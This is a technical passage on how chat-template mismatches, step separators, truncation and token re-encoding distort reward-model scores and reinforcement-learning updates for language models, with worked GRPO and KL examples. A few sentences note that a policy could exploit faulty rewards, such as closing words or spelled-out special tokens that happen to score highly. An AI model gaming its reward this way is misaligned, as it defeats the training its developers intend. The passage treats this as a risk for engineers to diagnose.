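When the scorers saw only the last user message and the final response, the response's score shifted on average by between 0.57 standard deviations (Tulu-3) and 1.08 (URM). These are averages of absolute shifts, so they don't show whether scores rose or fell and can't be compared directly with the margins above. They are several times the shift from rewording a prompt.

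Larger models' scores did not shift less. Skywork's V2 models based on Qwen3 all shifted by about the same amount, from 0.61 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.64 at 8 billion. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model shifted by 1.07. This is expected if the cause is missing information, which a larger model cannot supply.

The researchers then kept all the user messages and removed only the earlier assistant turns. The shift was smaller for most scorers, between 0.28 and 0.60 standard deviations for 16 of the 17. For DPA-Mistral it was 1.40, twice its shift with only the last user message. Removing the assistant turns leaves several user turns in a row, which may be rare in that model's training data.

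The history a reward model needs depends on the conversation and on the model. When a program drops early messages to save space, keeping the user's messages may not be enough, and keeping more text may not always be better. Scoring a sample of shorter conversations with and without their history can help estimate how much the scores would change for conversations that don't fit.

### When a chat template makes the reward worse

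So far, the safest choice has been the reward model's native format, but this advice can fail when the reward comes from an ordinary language model's token probabilities. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for robots, with models that read both video and text.

The program shows the model the first part of a video and a sentence stating that the robot in it completes a given task. It then asks whether the statement is true, and the prompt ends just before the answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True":

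r_t = log P("True" | video up to time t, task).

The model needs no additional training and never writes out an answer. If the method works, the reward rises as the robot gets closer to finishing the task.

Chen and colleagues measure this with value-order correlation, the rank correlation between the order of the video frames in time and the order of their scores. It is 1 if the scores rise throughout, −1 if they fall throughout, and near 0 if they have no consistent trend. The comparison used successful attempts, in which progress should generally increase.

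They scored the prompt as plain text and again inside a chat template. The three datasets are recordings of different robot arms.

| Dataset | Qwen3-VL-8B, plain text | Qwen3-VL-8B, chat template | Molmo2-8B, plain text | Molmo2-8B, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bimanual YAM | 0.947 | 0.269 | 0.570 | 0.408 |
| Franka | 0.943 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.615 |
| Single-arm YAM | 0.946 | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.546 |
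| Mean | 0.945 | 0.500 | 0.652 | 0.523 |

The chat template lowered the correlation in every case, by almost half on average for Qwen3-VL-8B and by a fifth for Molmo2-8B. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the drop also varied widely between datasets. It was moderate on the single-arm recordings, but the correlation largely disappeared on the two-armed robot's recordings, so a test on the single-arm recordings alone would have understated the problem.

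The position where the probability of "True" is read may again explain this. In plain text, the words just before that position are "The answer is:", so "True" is a natural next word. A chat template normally puts structural markers between the question and the reply. After those markers, a chat model may tend to start with a full sentence, so the probability of "True" would depend on how the model usually starts replies as well as on the video.

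The chat format also affects comparisons between models. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro always applies one. On 33 robot datasets, Gemini scored 0.430 with this method, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.874 with plain text. Chen and colleagues say the enforced format may partly explain Gemini's weaker result. Nobody outside Google can separate the format's effect from the model's ability without a version of Gemini that accepts plain text.

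Value-order correlation can't show on its own whether a reward depends on the task, because a score that rose with the length of the video would get a perfect 1 on any task. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired videos with the wrong instruction, much as *Poolwise* does with prompts, and the average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04. But they compared the template with plain text only on the ordering of frames, so it is unclear how much the template affects the reward's dependence on the instruction.

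Developers using methods of this kind must test the format and the answer word together. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability separated successful from failed attempts most clearly and it was a single token in the vocabularies they used. In another vocabulary, the word could be several tokens, and a program that read only the first would not measure the probability of the whole word.

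### Scores at the end of each reasoning step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response, so it produces scores at several positions, each of which depends on a marker or separator.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a common layout. The problem x comes first, and a special marker follows each step s₁, s₂ and so on. The model produces a score at each marker. Since each position can use only earlier tokens, the score after step t depends on the problem and the steps up to t. In that work it estimates

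q_t = P(final answer is correct | x, s₁, …, s_t).

Other process reward models estimate whether the step itself is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a correct step does not necessarily lead toward the solution.

Step separators differ even between closely related models. *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step* describes a process reward model that marks steps with one reserved token. The scoring layers produce an output at every token, and the code selects the outputs where the token ID matches the marker. ZaandaTeika's *Qwen2.5-1.5B-SHARP-GSM8K-proc_30-70-Math-proc_10-90* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same architecture. It separates steps with two newlines and puts the label on each step's last token, so code written for one model would read scores at the wrong positions in the other.

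Reward models trained on whole responses can also score partial ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests this by taking the score at the newline after each step and subtracting the score at the end of the previous step. Reading a score at the wrong token then affects two steps, because both differences use that score.

Users can easily confuse the text that separates steps with the token that marks where to read scores. In *question about the step separato "\n\n"*, pixas asked why the instructions for a process reward model recommended double newlines when the example code joined the steps with a special token. The reply explained that the newlines only split a response from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct into steps. The program then puts the special token at each position to be scored. A user who joined the steps with newlines and left out the token would have no positions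 from which to read scores.

Ordinary text is a riskier separator than a reserved token, because a tokenizer can merge it with its neighbours. In Llama 3's vocabulary, a full stop is token 13 and two newlines are token 271, but a full stop followed by two newlines is the single token 382. Suppose a developer encodes each step separately and then appends the separator's ID, as the sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does. A step that ends in a full stop then ends in 13, 271, and the model learns to score at 271. If another program encodes the whole solution as one string, the same step ends in 382, so a search for 271 misses the end of that step.

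The program may still return a reward. If it averages the step scores or takes the lowest, it uses only the steps it found, and the missing step could be the one with the error. Reading the score at token 382 instead would give a number for every step, but the model didn't learn to score from that token.

hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* documents the same mechanism for a template marker. The training library Axolotl encodes the parts of a prompt separately and joins the IDs, whereas Hugging Face's templates join the text first. The opening bracket of Llama 2's instruction marker becomes 518 by the first method and 29961 by the second.

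*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) documents a closely related case. The paper's reward model scores each sentence at an added end token. The policy's response doesn't contain these tokens, so the trainer must find the last token of each sentence in the policy's sequence. Token positions may not match between the versions with and without end tokens, because the tokenizer can merge characters across a sentence boundary.

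The solution was to use the tokenizer's offset mapping, which records the characters each token covers. The program finds each sentence boundary in the text, marks the token there with a 1 to receive the sentence's reward, and marks all other tokens with a 0. The same method would work for a process reward model with a text separator. It would find the right place in the policy's sequence, but the reward model's own input would still need the separator in the form that model learned.

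The program should also check that the number of scores equals the number of steps, and stop if it doesn't. The counts still match when a score is read one token off, so a developer should print the token at each scored position for a few solutions.

### Effects on training

All these comparisons use responses recorded before the test. None compares a policy trained with a deliberately broken reward template to one trained with a correct template. Such an experiment would have to start both training runs from the same policy and judge the results with a separate evaluator that uses the correct format.

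The effect on training is hard to predict from the scoring tests, because training changes the policy's responses to increase the reward. With the native format, every score comes from the same end marker. If that marker is missing, the score comes from the last token of the response, which the policy generates. Training could then favour a particular closing word or punctuation mark because it happens to score highly. None of the recorded responses in *Poolwise* came from a policy trained on such scores, so the effect in training could be larger than the margins suggest, or smaller if the faulty scores still rank most responses to the same prompt correctly.

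## Which scoring errors cancel in training and which change the outcome

A format mismatch can change every score from a reward model and still leave training unaffected, because most training methods use only the differences between scores. What matters is how the error varies from one response to another. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x in the reward model's native format, and r′(x, y) the score in the wrong format. Then

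r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + c(x) + d(x, y).

The factor a scales all scores. The shift c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt but can differ between prompts. The remaining error, d(x, y), depends on the response.

The split isn't unique, since d could account for the whole change. A developer can get an informative split by scoring the same responses in both formats and fitting a straight line to the pairs of scores for each prompt. The slope estimates a, the intercept estimates c(x), and each response's distance from the line estimates d(x, y).

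### Four responses to one prompt

The following example uses invented numbers. A policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1 in its native format. The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the formula that turns scores into advantages:

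advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √1.25, or about 1.118, so A's advantage is 1.5 / 1.118 = 1.34. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares this method with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives both versions.

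| Case | Scores of A, B, C, D | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native format | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Every score falls by 3 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Every score halves | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.75, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Only A's score falls, by 4 | −2, 1, 0, −1 | −1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | −1.34, 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 |
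| All scores are equal | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Lowering every score in a group by 3 doesn't change the advantages, because the group mean also falls by 3. Halving every score also halves the standard deviation, so it changes the advantages only if the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The penalty on A gives the best response the lowest advantage, so training makes it less likely. The other three scores are still correct, but the penalty lowers the group mean by 1, which makes C's advantage positive. Training therefore reinforces C, even though it is below average when A is scored correctly. The four advantages are the same numbers as before in a different order, so a log of their average and spread would look normal.

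### Why a shared shift cancels

For any two responses to the same prompt, the difference between the faulty scores is

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = a·[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] + d(x, y₁) − d(x, y₂).

The shift c(x) cancels in this difference, so it does not affect pairwise accuracy, the Bradley-Terry loss or best-of-n selection. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the difference. The Bradley-Terry loss, the usual training loss for reward models, uses the difference in the formula for preference probabilities from the first section. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt, so it depends only on their ranking.

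Multiplying the scores by a positive factor a keeps the ranking the same but changes the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A has a 73 percent chance of beating B under the native scores and a 62 percent chance when the scores are halved.

Training methods that don't subtract a group mean are less reliable at cancelling a score shift shared by all responses to a prompt. Bay and Yearick restate the standard result that subtracting a baseline independent of the response reduces noise in the update without changing its expected value. An uncorrected shift therefore adds noise but doesn't push the policy in a particular direction on average. Subtracting one mean from a batch of many prompts doesn't remove the differences between their shifts.

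For the error to cancel, the mismatch must also shift every score in the comparison by the same amount. Suppose a program gives unfinished responses a fixed score of −2 instead of sending them to the reward model. In the native format, an unfinished response would rank below D. If the mismatch lowers the other scores by 3, the unfinished response ties with B and ranks above C and D. The same problem affects comparisons between two policies scored in different formats.

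### Scale and the KL penalty

Many training methods add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, usually the model from before training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximizes the average reward minus this penalty:

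π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing r with r′ turns the exponential into three factors:

exp(r′/β) = exp(c(x)/β) · exp(r(x, y)/(β/a)) · exp(d(x, y)/β).

The first factor is the same for every response, so it cancels with Z(x). The second is the original expression with β/a in place of β, so halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The third factor multiplies each response's probability by a different amount.

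In the example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write each response and β is 1. The native scores give A, B, C and D final probabilities of 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. Halving the scores reduces A's probability to 46 percent but keeps the responses in the same order. The penalty of 4 on A reduces its probability to 3 percent and raises B's to 64 percent. A smaller β magnifies the effect of errors. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.23 in one response's score changes its odds against another response by a factor of ten.

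These results describe the standard objective, and GRPO behaves differently. Vojnovic and Yun show that the policy GRPO converges to doesn't have this exponential form. For very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation σ has the same effect as replacing β with βσ. Rescaling the scores multiplies σ and the score differences by the same factor, so it cancels. Without the division, rescaling changes the balance between reward and penalty.

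Rescaling can also matter when the program adds several rewards together. If a format mismatch halves the reward model's scores but not a rule-based reward, the rule gets twice its intended relative weight. Dividing the total by its standard deviation can't correct this.

### The cost of dividing by the standard deviation

The division removes scale errors but enlarges small response-dependent errors. For example, scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99 give exactly the same advantages after the division as 2, 1, 0 and −1. A penalty of 0.04 on A therefore distorts the advantages as much as the earlier penalty of 4 did.

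*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this effect for noisy reward models. The division gives every prompt the same total variance, even if most of that variance is noise. In its experiments, removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

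Both results concern noise in general, not formatting, but they suggest that a format error too small to affect a benchmark could still matter late in training, when a policy's responses to a prompt may be very similar in quality.

In groups of two, the size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect the advantages. Vojnovic and Yun show that the higher-scoring response always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, a penalty of 0.9 on A changes neither advantage, but a penalty of 1.1 reverses both.

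### Format faults that depend on the response

If y₁ is the better response, the faulty scores reverse the ranking when

d(x, y₂) − d(x, y₁) > a·[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)].

Random scoring errors partly average out over many groups. But errors from format mismatches often depend on something the policy controls, such as response length, so training can push the policy consistently in one direction.

An end marker that appears only in finished responses is one example, because the reward model then scores unfinished responses at an ordinary token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which studies training on a summarization task, found that the reward model's outputs at ordinary tokens were almost always negative. With such a reward model, the fault would usually penalize unfinished responses. Nobody chose the size of that penalty, though the behavior may look sensible, and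 another reward model might give unfinished responses a bonus.

Truncation affects only the responses that exceed the reward model's length limit. If only one of the responses being compared is too long, it loses its ending while the others stay intact, and the policy could learn to write shorter answers.

Removing reasoning can also affect responses unequally. When a template deletes the reasoning, an answer that restates its argument loses little, but one that says only "So it must be the second option" is left with no argument to support it. DeepSeek's template deletes only finished reasoning, so complete answers are scored without their reasoning against responses that still contain unfinished reasoning.

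Text that spells out special tokens changes the scores of only the responses that contain it. If it raises those scores, the policy can exploit it.

Faults in the prompt, such as a missing start marker or an extra system prompt, are the same for every response, so most of the error is probably in c(x). But d may not be zero. For instance, an extra system prompt that names the assistant may raise the score of one answer to "Who are you?" and lower the others.

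A shift can also become response-dependent when the policy starts writing a new kind of response. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such a case, although its "template" is the genre of a text, not a chat template. Suppose a reward model is trained on academic papers written for one prompt and short briefs written for another. It may learn to add a higher constant to the papers' scores, which doesn't affect rankings within either set. But if the policy answers the second prompt with a paper, that response may get the higher constant and outscore a proper brief.

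In one example, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A standard reward model scored a technology article (−3.01) higher than an advertisement (−3.15). A version trained to estimate and remove the bias ranked the advertisement higher. The score shift caused by a wrong chat format might also vary between responses, so a check on responses recorded before training may not hold for later ones.

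### Groups with identical rewards

When all scores in a group are equal, the advantage formula gives 0/0, which Vojnovic and Yun define as zero. The group then contributes no reward signal to the update, though a KL penalty can still change the policy.

A format fault can cause this by making a rule reject every response, as in the Open-R1 case. Truncation can also cause it with a scalar reward model. If a long prompt fills the reward model's length limit and the program truncates from the right, it removes all four responses and the model scores the same input four times. In the formula, a and d are then zero and only c(x) remains.

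For rewards of 1 or 0, Bay and Yearick derive how the size of the update depends on the number of correct responses. If k of G responses are correct, GRPO's update is

√(k(G − k))/G · (s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are the average directions in parameter space that make the correct and incorrect responses more likely. In a group of four, the first factor is 0.5 with two correct responses, 0.43 with one and 0 with none. If a strict rule rejects one of two correct answers, the update is therefore only slightly smaller, but it now pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

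Groups with identical rewards are also common when there is no fault. From the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. A high share of such groups is therefore weak evidence of a format fault, unless it reaches 100 percent or rises suddenly after a software change.

Another method, DAPO, discards these groups and samples more to replace them. This saves computation on uninformative problems, but it can hide a fault that affects only one kind of prompt. For example, if a parser rejects every response with a tool call, prompts that require tool calls disappear from the updates while training continues on the rest.

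### Selection across prompts

Reward models also select training data from pools of responses to many prompts, and there the shift c(x) no longer cancels. Suppose a program accepts every response that scores above 0.5. It accepts A and B in the native format, none of the four responses if their scores fall by 3, and all four if they rise by 3. The ranking is correct in all three cases, so pairwise accuracy stays at 100 percent.

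Keeping a fixed share of the pool, such as the best 30 percent, protects against a score shift only if the shift is the same for all prompts. If a format fault lowers only the scores for multi-turn conversations, the program keeps fewer of them and fills their places with weaker responses to other prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much such shifts can matter. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and selected the top-scoring 30 percent of responses across all prompts. They then subtracted the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt from each response's score and selected again. This replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses, even though the rankings within each prompt stayed the same.

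The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell most for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, from 3.27 to 2.94. Random selection would give 2.83, so the shift removed about three quarters of the benefit of using that reward model. The subtraction removed information about which prompts had good responses. A format fault would shift scores differently, so its effect could be smaller or larger.

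Benchmarks that compare responses to the same prompt can't detect an error that adds a different constant to each prompt's scores. For example, it would not change which response ranks first on any of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* (2025). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models on calibration and downstream behavior as well as pairwise accuracy.

A reward model with higher pairwise accuracy can select worse responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. The models without this target had slightly higher pairwise accuracy, 0.761 against 0.753, but selected responses rated 0.118 points lower.

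Thresholds can fail on a new dataset even when the format is correct. Thresholds that kept 30 percent of responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but on HelpSteer2 they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six reward models. If the acceptance rate jumps when a developer changes both the dataset and the template, the developer can't tell from the rate alone which change was responsible.

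## Re-encoding sampled text before the policy update

Even when the reward is correct, the trainer can apply it to the wrong tokens. The update needs the exact token IDs the policy sampled, but many pipelines keep only the text, and encoding it again for the trainer can produce different IDs. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* calls this retokenization drift. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* lists it first among three causes of mismatched probabilities when an agent reaches the policy through a text interface.

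A separate reward model with its own vocabulary needs re-encoded text. The policy's own update does not. For each sampled token x_t, a basic policy-gradient method uses

advantage · log π(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

Re-encoding can replace the sampled token x_t, so the trainer adjusts the probability of a token that the policy didn't choose. It can also change a token before x_t, so the trainer evaluates x_t and every later token in a different context from the one in which the policy sampled them.

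The risk is greatest with tool-using agents, where the policy writes a tool call, a program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the policy continues. The obvious implementation keeps a message list and renders all of it again before every turn. A coding task can take 30 to 50 turns, so the pipeline may decode and re-encode the same early response dozens of times.

### Three ways the tokens change

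Sometimes the tokenizer splits the text into different tokens from the ones the policy sampled, as in the earlier example of "hello". *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the number of tokens stays the same. The policy samples "having" as "h" and "aving", and the tokenizer later encodes it as "hav" and "ing".

Tool calls can change when a program writes them out again. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives the example of a policy that writes `{"cmd":"ls"}` with no spaces. The server parses the call into a structured field, and on the next turn the template writes it as `{"cmd": "ls"}`. The fields can also change order. Some servers also repair invalid syntax, as He and colleagues point out. The trainer may then reward the policy for a well-formed call that it never wrote.

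Templates can also rewrite earlier turns. Kimi K2's template, like Qwen3's, deletes the reasoning that comes before the last user message. This affects agents whose harness, the program that manages their tools and context, sends tool output as user messages, as Terminus-2 does with terminal output. Each new message then removes the reasoning that the policy wrote in the previous turn.

A changed token split is the only one of the three causes that always leaves the text the same, so comparing strings can never catch it. Dong and Qin, whose experiments come later in this section, tested the other two causes on examples they constructed. Reapplying the template changed the text in four of six cases, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. Comparing strings can therefore catch deleted reasoning or a rewritten call.

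### Keeping the sampled tokens

The remedy is to train on the sampled IDs and never re-encode the decoded text, a rule called token-in, token-out. Hugging Face describes a loop that follows this rule.

1. Render and encode the opening messages once, and put the IDs in a buffer. Alongside it, keep a loss mask, a list that tells the trainer which tokens to train on. The opening messages get zeros.

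2. Send the buffer to the inference server as token IDs. Append the IDs that the policy samples, unchanged, and give them ones in the mask. vLLM, a widely used inference program, returns the IDs if the request sets `return_token_ids` to true.

3. Decode a copy of the new tokens to look for a tool call. Use this text only to run the tool, and never put it back into the prompt.

4. Find the tokens for the tool result by subtraction. Render a short dummy conversation that ends in a tool call. Then render it again with the result and a generation prompt added, and remove the first sequence from the start of the second.

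5. Append the remaining tokens to the buffer, with zeros in the mask because the policy didn't write them.

6. Return to step 2 until the policy answers without a tool call or reaches its length limit. The trainer then uses the buffer as it stands.

If a calculator returns "4" to a Qwen2.5 policy, the subtraction leaves 18 tokens. One is the "4", and the other 17 enclose it in tags inside a user turn and open the next assistant turn. The dummy conversation doesn't need to resemble the real one, because these tokens depend only on the tool message and the template's rules for joining turns.

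The loop also handles responses that hit the length limit. The buffer ends there, and an unclosed reasoning block is harmless because nothing has to parse it again.

A newline can be lost between the sampled tokens and the appended ones. As the first section showed, a Qwen policy stops before the newline that its template writes after the end marker. Subtracting the first rendering also removes this newline, so the next turn would start directly after the end marker. Training would still be consistent if the policy sampled from the same buffer, but the context would differ slightly from the policy's native format. Miles, the training framework that LMSYS describes, adds the newline before the tool result.

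GLM-4.7 ends its turn by sampling the marker that opens the next message, and user messages and tool results have different markers. If the harness then sends the other kind of message, the buffer contains the wrong marker. Miles replaces it with the correct one and sets the new marker's mask to zero, so the policy isn't trained on a marker it didn't sample.

### The condition on the template

Subtraction works only if adding a tool result leaves everything before it unchanged. This condition is called prefix preservation:

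render(user, tool call, tool result) must begin with render(user, tool call), token for token.

The test takes about a dozen lines of code. It renders a dummy conversation with and without the tool result and checks whether the longer sequence starts with the shorter one. Hugging Face ran it on 19 model families, including versions of Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM, and 18 passed without changes.

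Qwen3 failed because of an empty reasoning block. When an assistant message contains no reasoning, the template writes an empty pair of think tags only if that message is last. Once a tool result follows it, the tags disappear. The first rendering is then too long, so subtracting it cuts off the start of the tool result's turn, including its opening marker. Replacing the template's condition for writing the tags with `true` fixes this, because the tags then always appear. TRL's function `get_training_chat_template` returns a corrected template for Qwen3 and several other families.

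The high pass rate applies only to tool messages. A template can pass the test and still delete reasoning when a user message arrives, as happens with harnesses like Terminus-2. Miles users therefore declare which roles the harness may add, and Miles selects a template that keeps earlier turns unchanged for those roles. LMSYS tested most of its supported models with tool, user and system messages, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 support only tool messages.

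verl's developers tried several other methods before they arrived at a similar subtraction. They first kept a list of each model's markers by hand, which was hard to maintain. They then rendered the real conversation with and without its newest message, but this failed for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, whose template deletes reasoning from a message once another follows it. The final method always uses the same short base, one system message and one user message. *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*, a blog post about this work, applies the method to any new message. If a program used it for the policy's own responses, it would keep the reasoning but could still change the token splits.

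### The case for a renderer for each model

Another approach replaces the chat template with a renderer, which is ordinary code written for one model family. The renderer turns messages into tokens, parses responses and adds new messages to an existing token sequence. Prime Intellect describes a library of renderers that also label each token with the index of the message it came from. The trainer can use these labels to build the loss mask.

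Renderers are easier to test and debug than templates. One test, suggested on the library's PyPI page, is to render the same conversation with the renderer and the official template and check that the tokens match. If a renderer can't extend a sequence safely, it returns nothing instead of a plausible but wrong sequence. Renderers also help when an inference service accepts only messages, since the token-in, token-out loop needs a server that accepts token IDs.

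However, someone has to write a renderer for each new model family and update it when the template changes. Hugging Face argues that renderers are unnecessary for most reinforcement learning, because keeping the sampled IDs avoids most of the errors that renderers guard against. That seems right when the trainer controls the inference server and the harness adds only tool messages. With other message types, a developer who doesn't write a renderer has to adapt the template instead, so skipping the renderer saves less effort.

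### When the agent rewrites its own history

Neither approach can keep one continuous sequence if the agent deliberately edits its history. Coding agents often replace a long history with a summary when the context window fills up. Others hand part of a task to a second agent and keep only its conclusion. The policy then generates its next response from a prompt that omits tokens it sampled earlier.

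Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as the prompt and training only on what follows. This is correct but wasteful. If an agent samples tens of thousands of tokens and summarizes them near the end, the update may use only a few hundred.

A less wasteful option is to start a new training sample at each rewrite. Every response then keeps the prompt the policy sampled it from, and the trainer doesn't have to discard any. But the trainer has to process shared text more than once, and one reward covers several samples.

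Splitting a rollout into several samples can distort the advantages if the baseline is averaged over samples. In an example from He and colleagues, two rollouts for the same prompt receive rewards of 1 and 0, and the first is split into three samples. Averaging over rollouts gives a baseline of 0.5, but averaging over samples gives 0.75, so the successful rollout's reward is only 0.25 above the baseline instead of 0.5. A change in tokenization can cause the same distortion if it forces the program to start a new sample, even though the change has nothing to do with response quality.

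### How training frameworks build their samples

The frameworks differ mainly in what they do when the next prompt doesn't contain the sampled tokens exactly. Training on every call separately would always be correct, but it is slow. In *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), merging calls into longer samples reduced the number of updates over three training steps from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2.

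In *ProRL Agent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that avoids the problem by using token IDs throughout. It sends IDs to the inference server, keeps the IDs of earlier responses and encodes only new messages. It can do this because it runs the agent loop itself.

The other frameworks place a proxy between the harness and the inference server. The harness still sends text, and the proxy records the tokens. AReaL and verl's Uni-Agent compare each new request with the recorded text and, if the two match, replace the re-encoded tokens with the sampled ones. He and colleagues object that this may give the trainer a different prompt from the one the policy received. Their objection applies if the inference server has already used the re-encoded prompt, but there is no mismatch if the replacement happens before the server generates the next response.

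Agent Lightning v1.0 joins two calls only if the second prompt begins with the exact tokens of the first prompt and its response. Otherwise it starts a new sample, so a change in tokenization adds computing time but doesn't alter the context. In a coding run, only 36 percent of rollouts remained a single sample, and the average rollout produced 2.4. Rollouts are also split for other reasons, so these figures don't measure how often re-encoding changes tokens. Agent Lightning computes advantages by rollout to avoid the distortion described above.

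Polar uses a looser condition. It checks that the second prompt begins with the first prompt, but not that the sampled response follows unchanged. It then takes the response from its own record and takes the text between responses from the new prompt. Xu and colleagues state correctly that the policy sampled every token the trainer learns from, but the context of those tokens can still differ. If the harness sent back a re-encoded response, the policy generated its next turn from the new tokenization, while the trainer uses the original one.

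T1, a terminal agent with 122 billion parameters, has the same limitation in one of its repair steps. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,402 training samples and found no changed tokens among those the trainer learned from, but this doesn't rule out changed splits in the context. They also report that the average gap between training and sampling log-probabilities fell from 0.021 to 0.013. However, they added both token-in, token-out and a second correction at once, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

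### How far a changed split moves one update

In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) isolated the effect of changed token splits by keeping the text, reward and advantage of every response fixed and changing only the tokens. Most of their tests used the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights.

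Each measurement compared three updates from the same checkpoint, in batches of eight responses. The first update used the sampled tokens. The second used the same responses, but with some tokens split into two shorter ones that spell the same text, such as "The" into "T" and "he". The third used a different batch from the same task, with no splits. The distance between two updates is

c = ‖ΔW₁ − ΔW₂‖ / average of ‖ΔW₁‖ and ‖ΔW₂‖,

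where ΔW is the change in the trained weights. The result is the ratio

R = average distance caused by splitting / average distance caused by changing the batch.

If R is 1, splitting tokens changes the update as much as training on different data would. That is a large change, since the updates from two different batches had a cosine similarity of only 0.308, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

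| Tokens split | Share of all tokens | R | Alignment across batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible token in each response | 4% | 0.715 | 0.160 |
| One random token in each response | 4% | 0.556 | 0.037 |
| Latest possible token in each response | 4% | 0.433 | 0.026 |
| Random tokens | 3% | 0.475 | 0.026 |
| Random tokens | 10% | 0.730 | 0.067 |
| Random tokens | about 33% | 0.945 | 0.145 |

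Splitting one random token in each response, about one token in 25, changed the update a little over half as much as using a different batch did. Splitting the earliest possible token changed it 1.65 times as much as splitting the latest. An early split affects the context of more tokens, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because R did not follow the share of the response after the first split. The earliest and latest tokens may also differ in kind, so position may not be the only cause.

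The effect appeared with several models and methods. R also rose with the share of split tokens in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on GSM8K. Training all the weights of the small model lowered the average R from 0.764 to 0.511. A large difference remained with each of five versions of the training objective, and also when comparing the raw gradients without an optimizer.

The last column of the table shows whether the errors point the same way from batch to batch. Dong and Qin took the difference between the split and unsplit updates for each batch and measured how well these differences aligned. A value of 0 means the differences have no shared direction, and 1 means they are identical. Differences caused by changing the batch scored about 0.01.

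Even a small alignment matters if it persists, because the shared error accumulates across batches. With an alignment of 0.160, the shared part of the error would outweigh the rest after about seven batches. This assumes that the direction stays the same as the policy changes. Dong and Qin found alignment at three checkpoints but did not test whether the direction was the same at each.

### Why reweighting doesn't solve it

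Trainers often correct for small mismatches by weighting some tokens more than others. Dong and Qin prove that, in a simple model, no choice of weights can make two tokenizations agree.

Suppose two policies can generate only the strings aa, ab, ba and bb. The first treats each string as a single token and stores four scores in one row. The second writes one letter at a time and has three rows of scores, one for the first letter, one for the letter after a, and one for the letter after b. Both policies start with the same probabilities for the four strings, and both sample ab.

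In the first policy, a training step of size λ changes all four scores, because raising the probability of one string lowers the others. The scores of ba and bb fall in proportion to their probabilities, so

change in log(P(ba)/P(bb)) = λ · (P(bb) − P(ba)).

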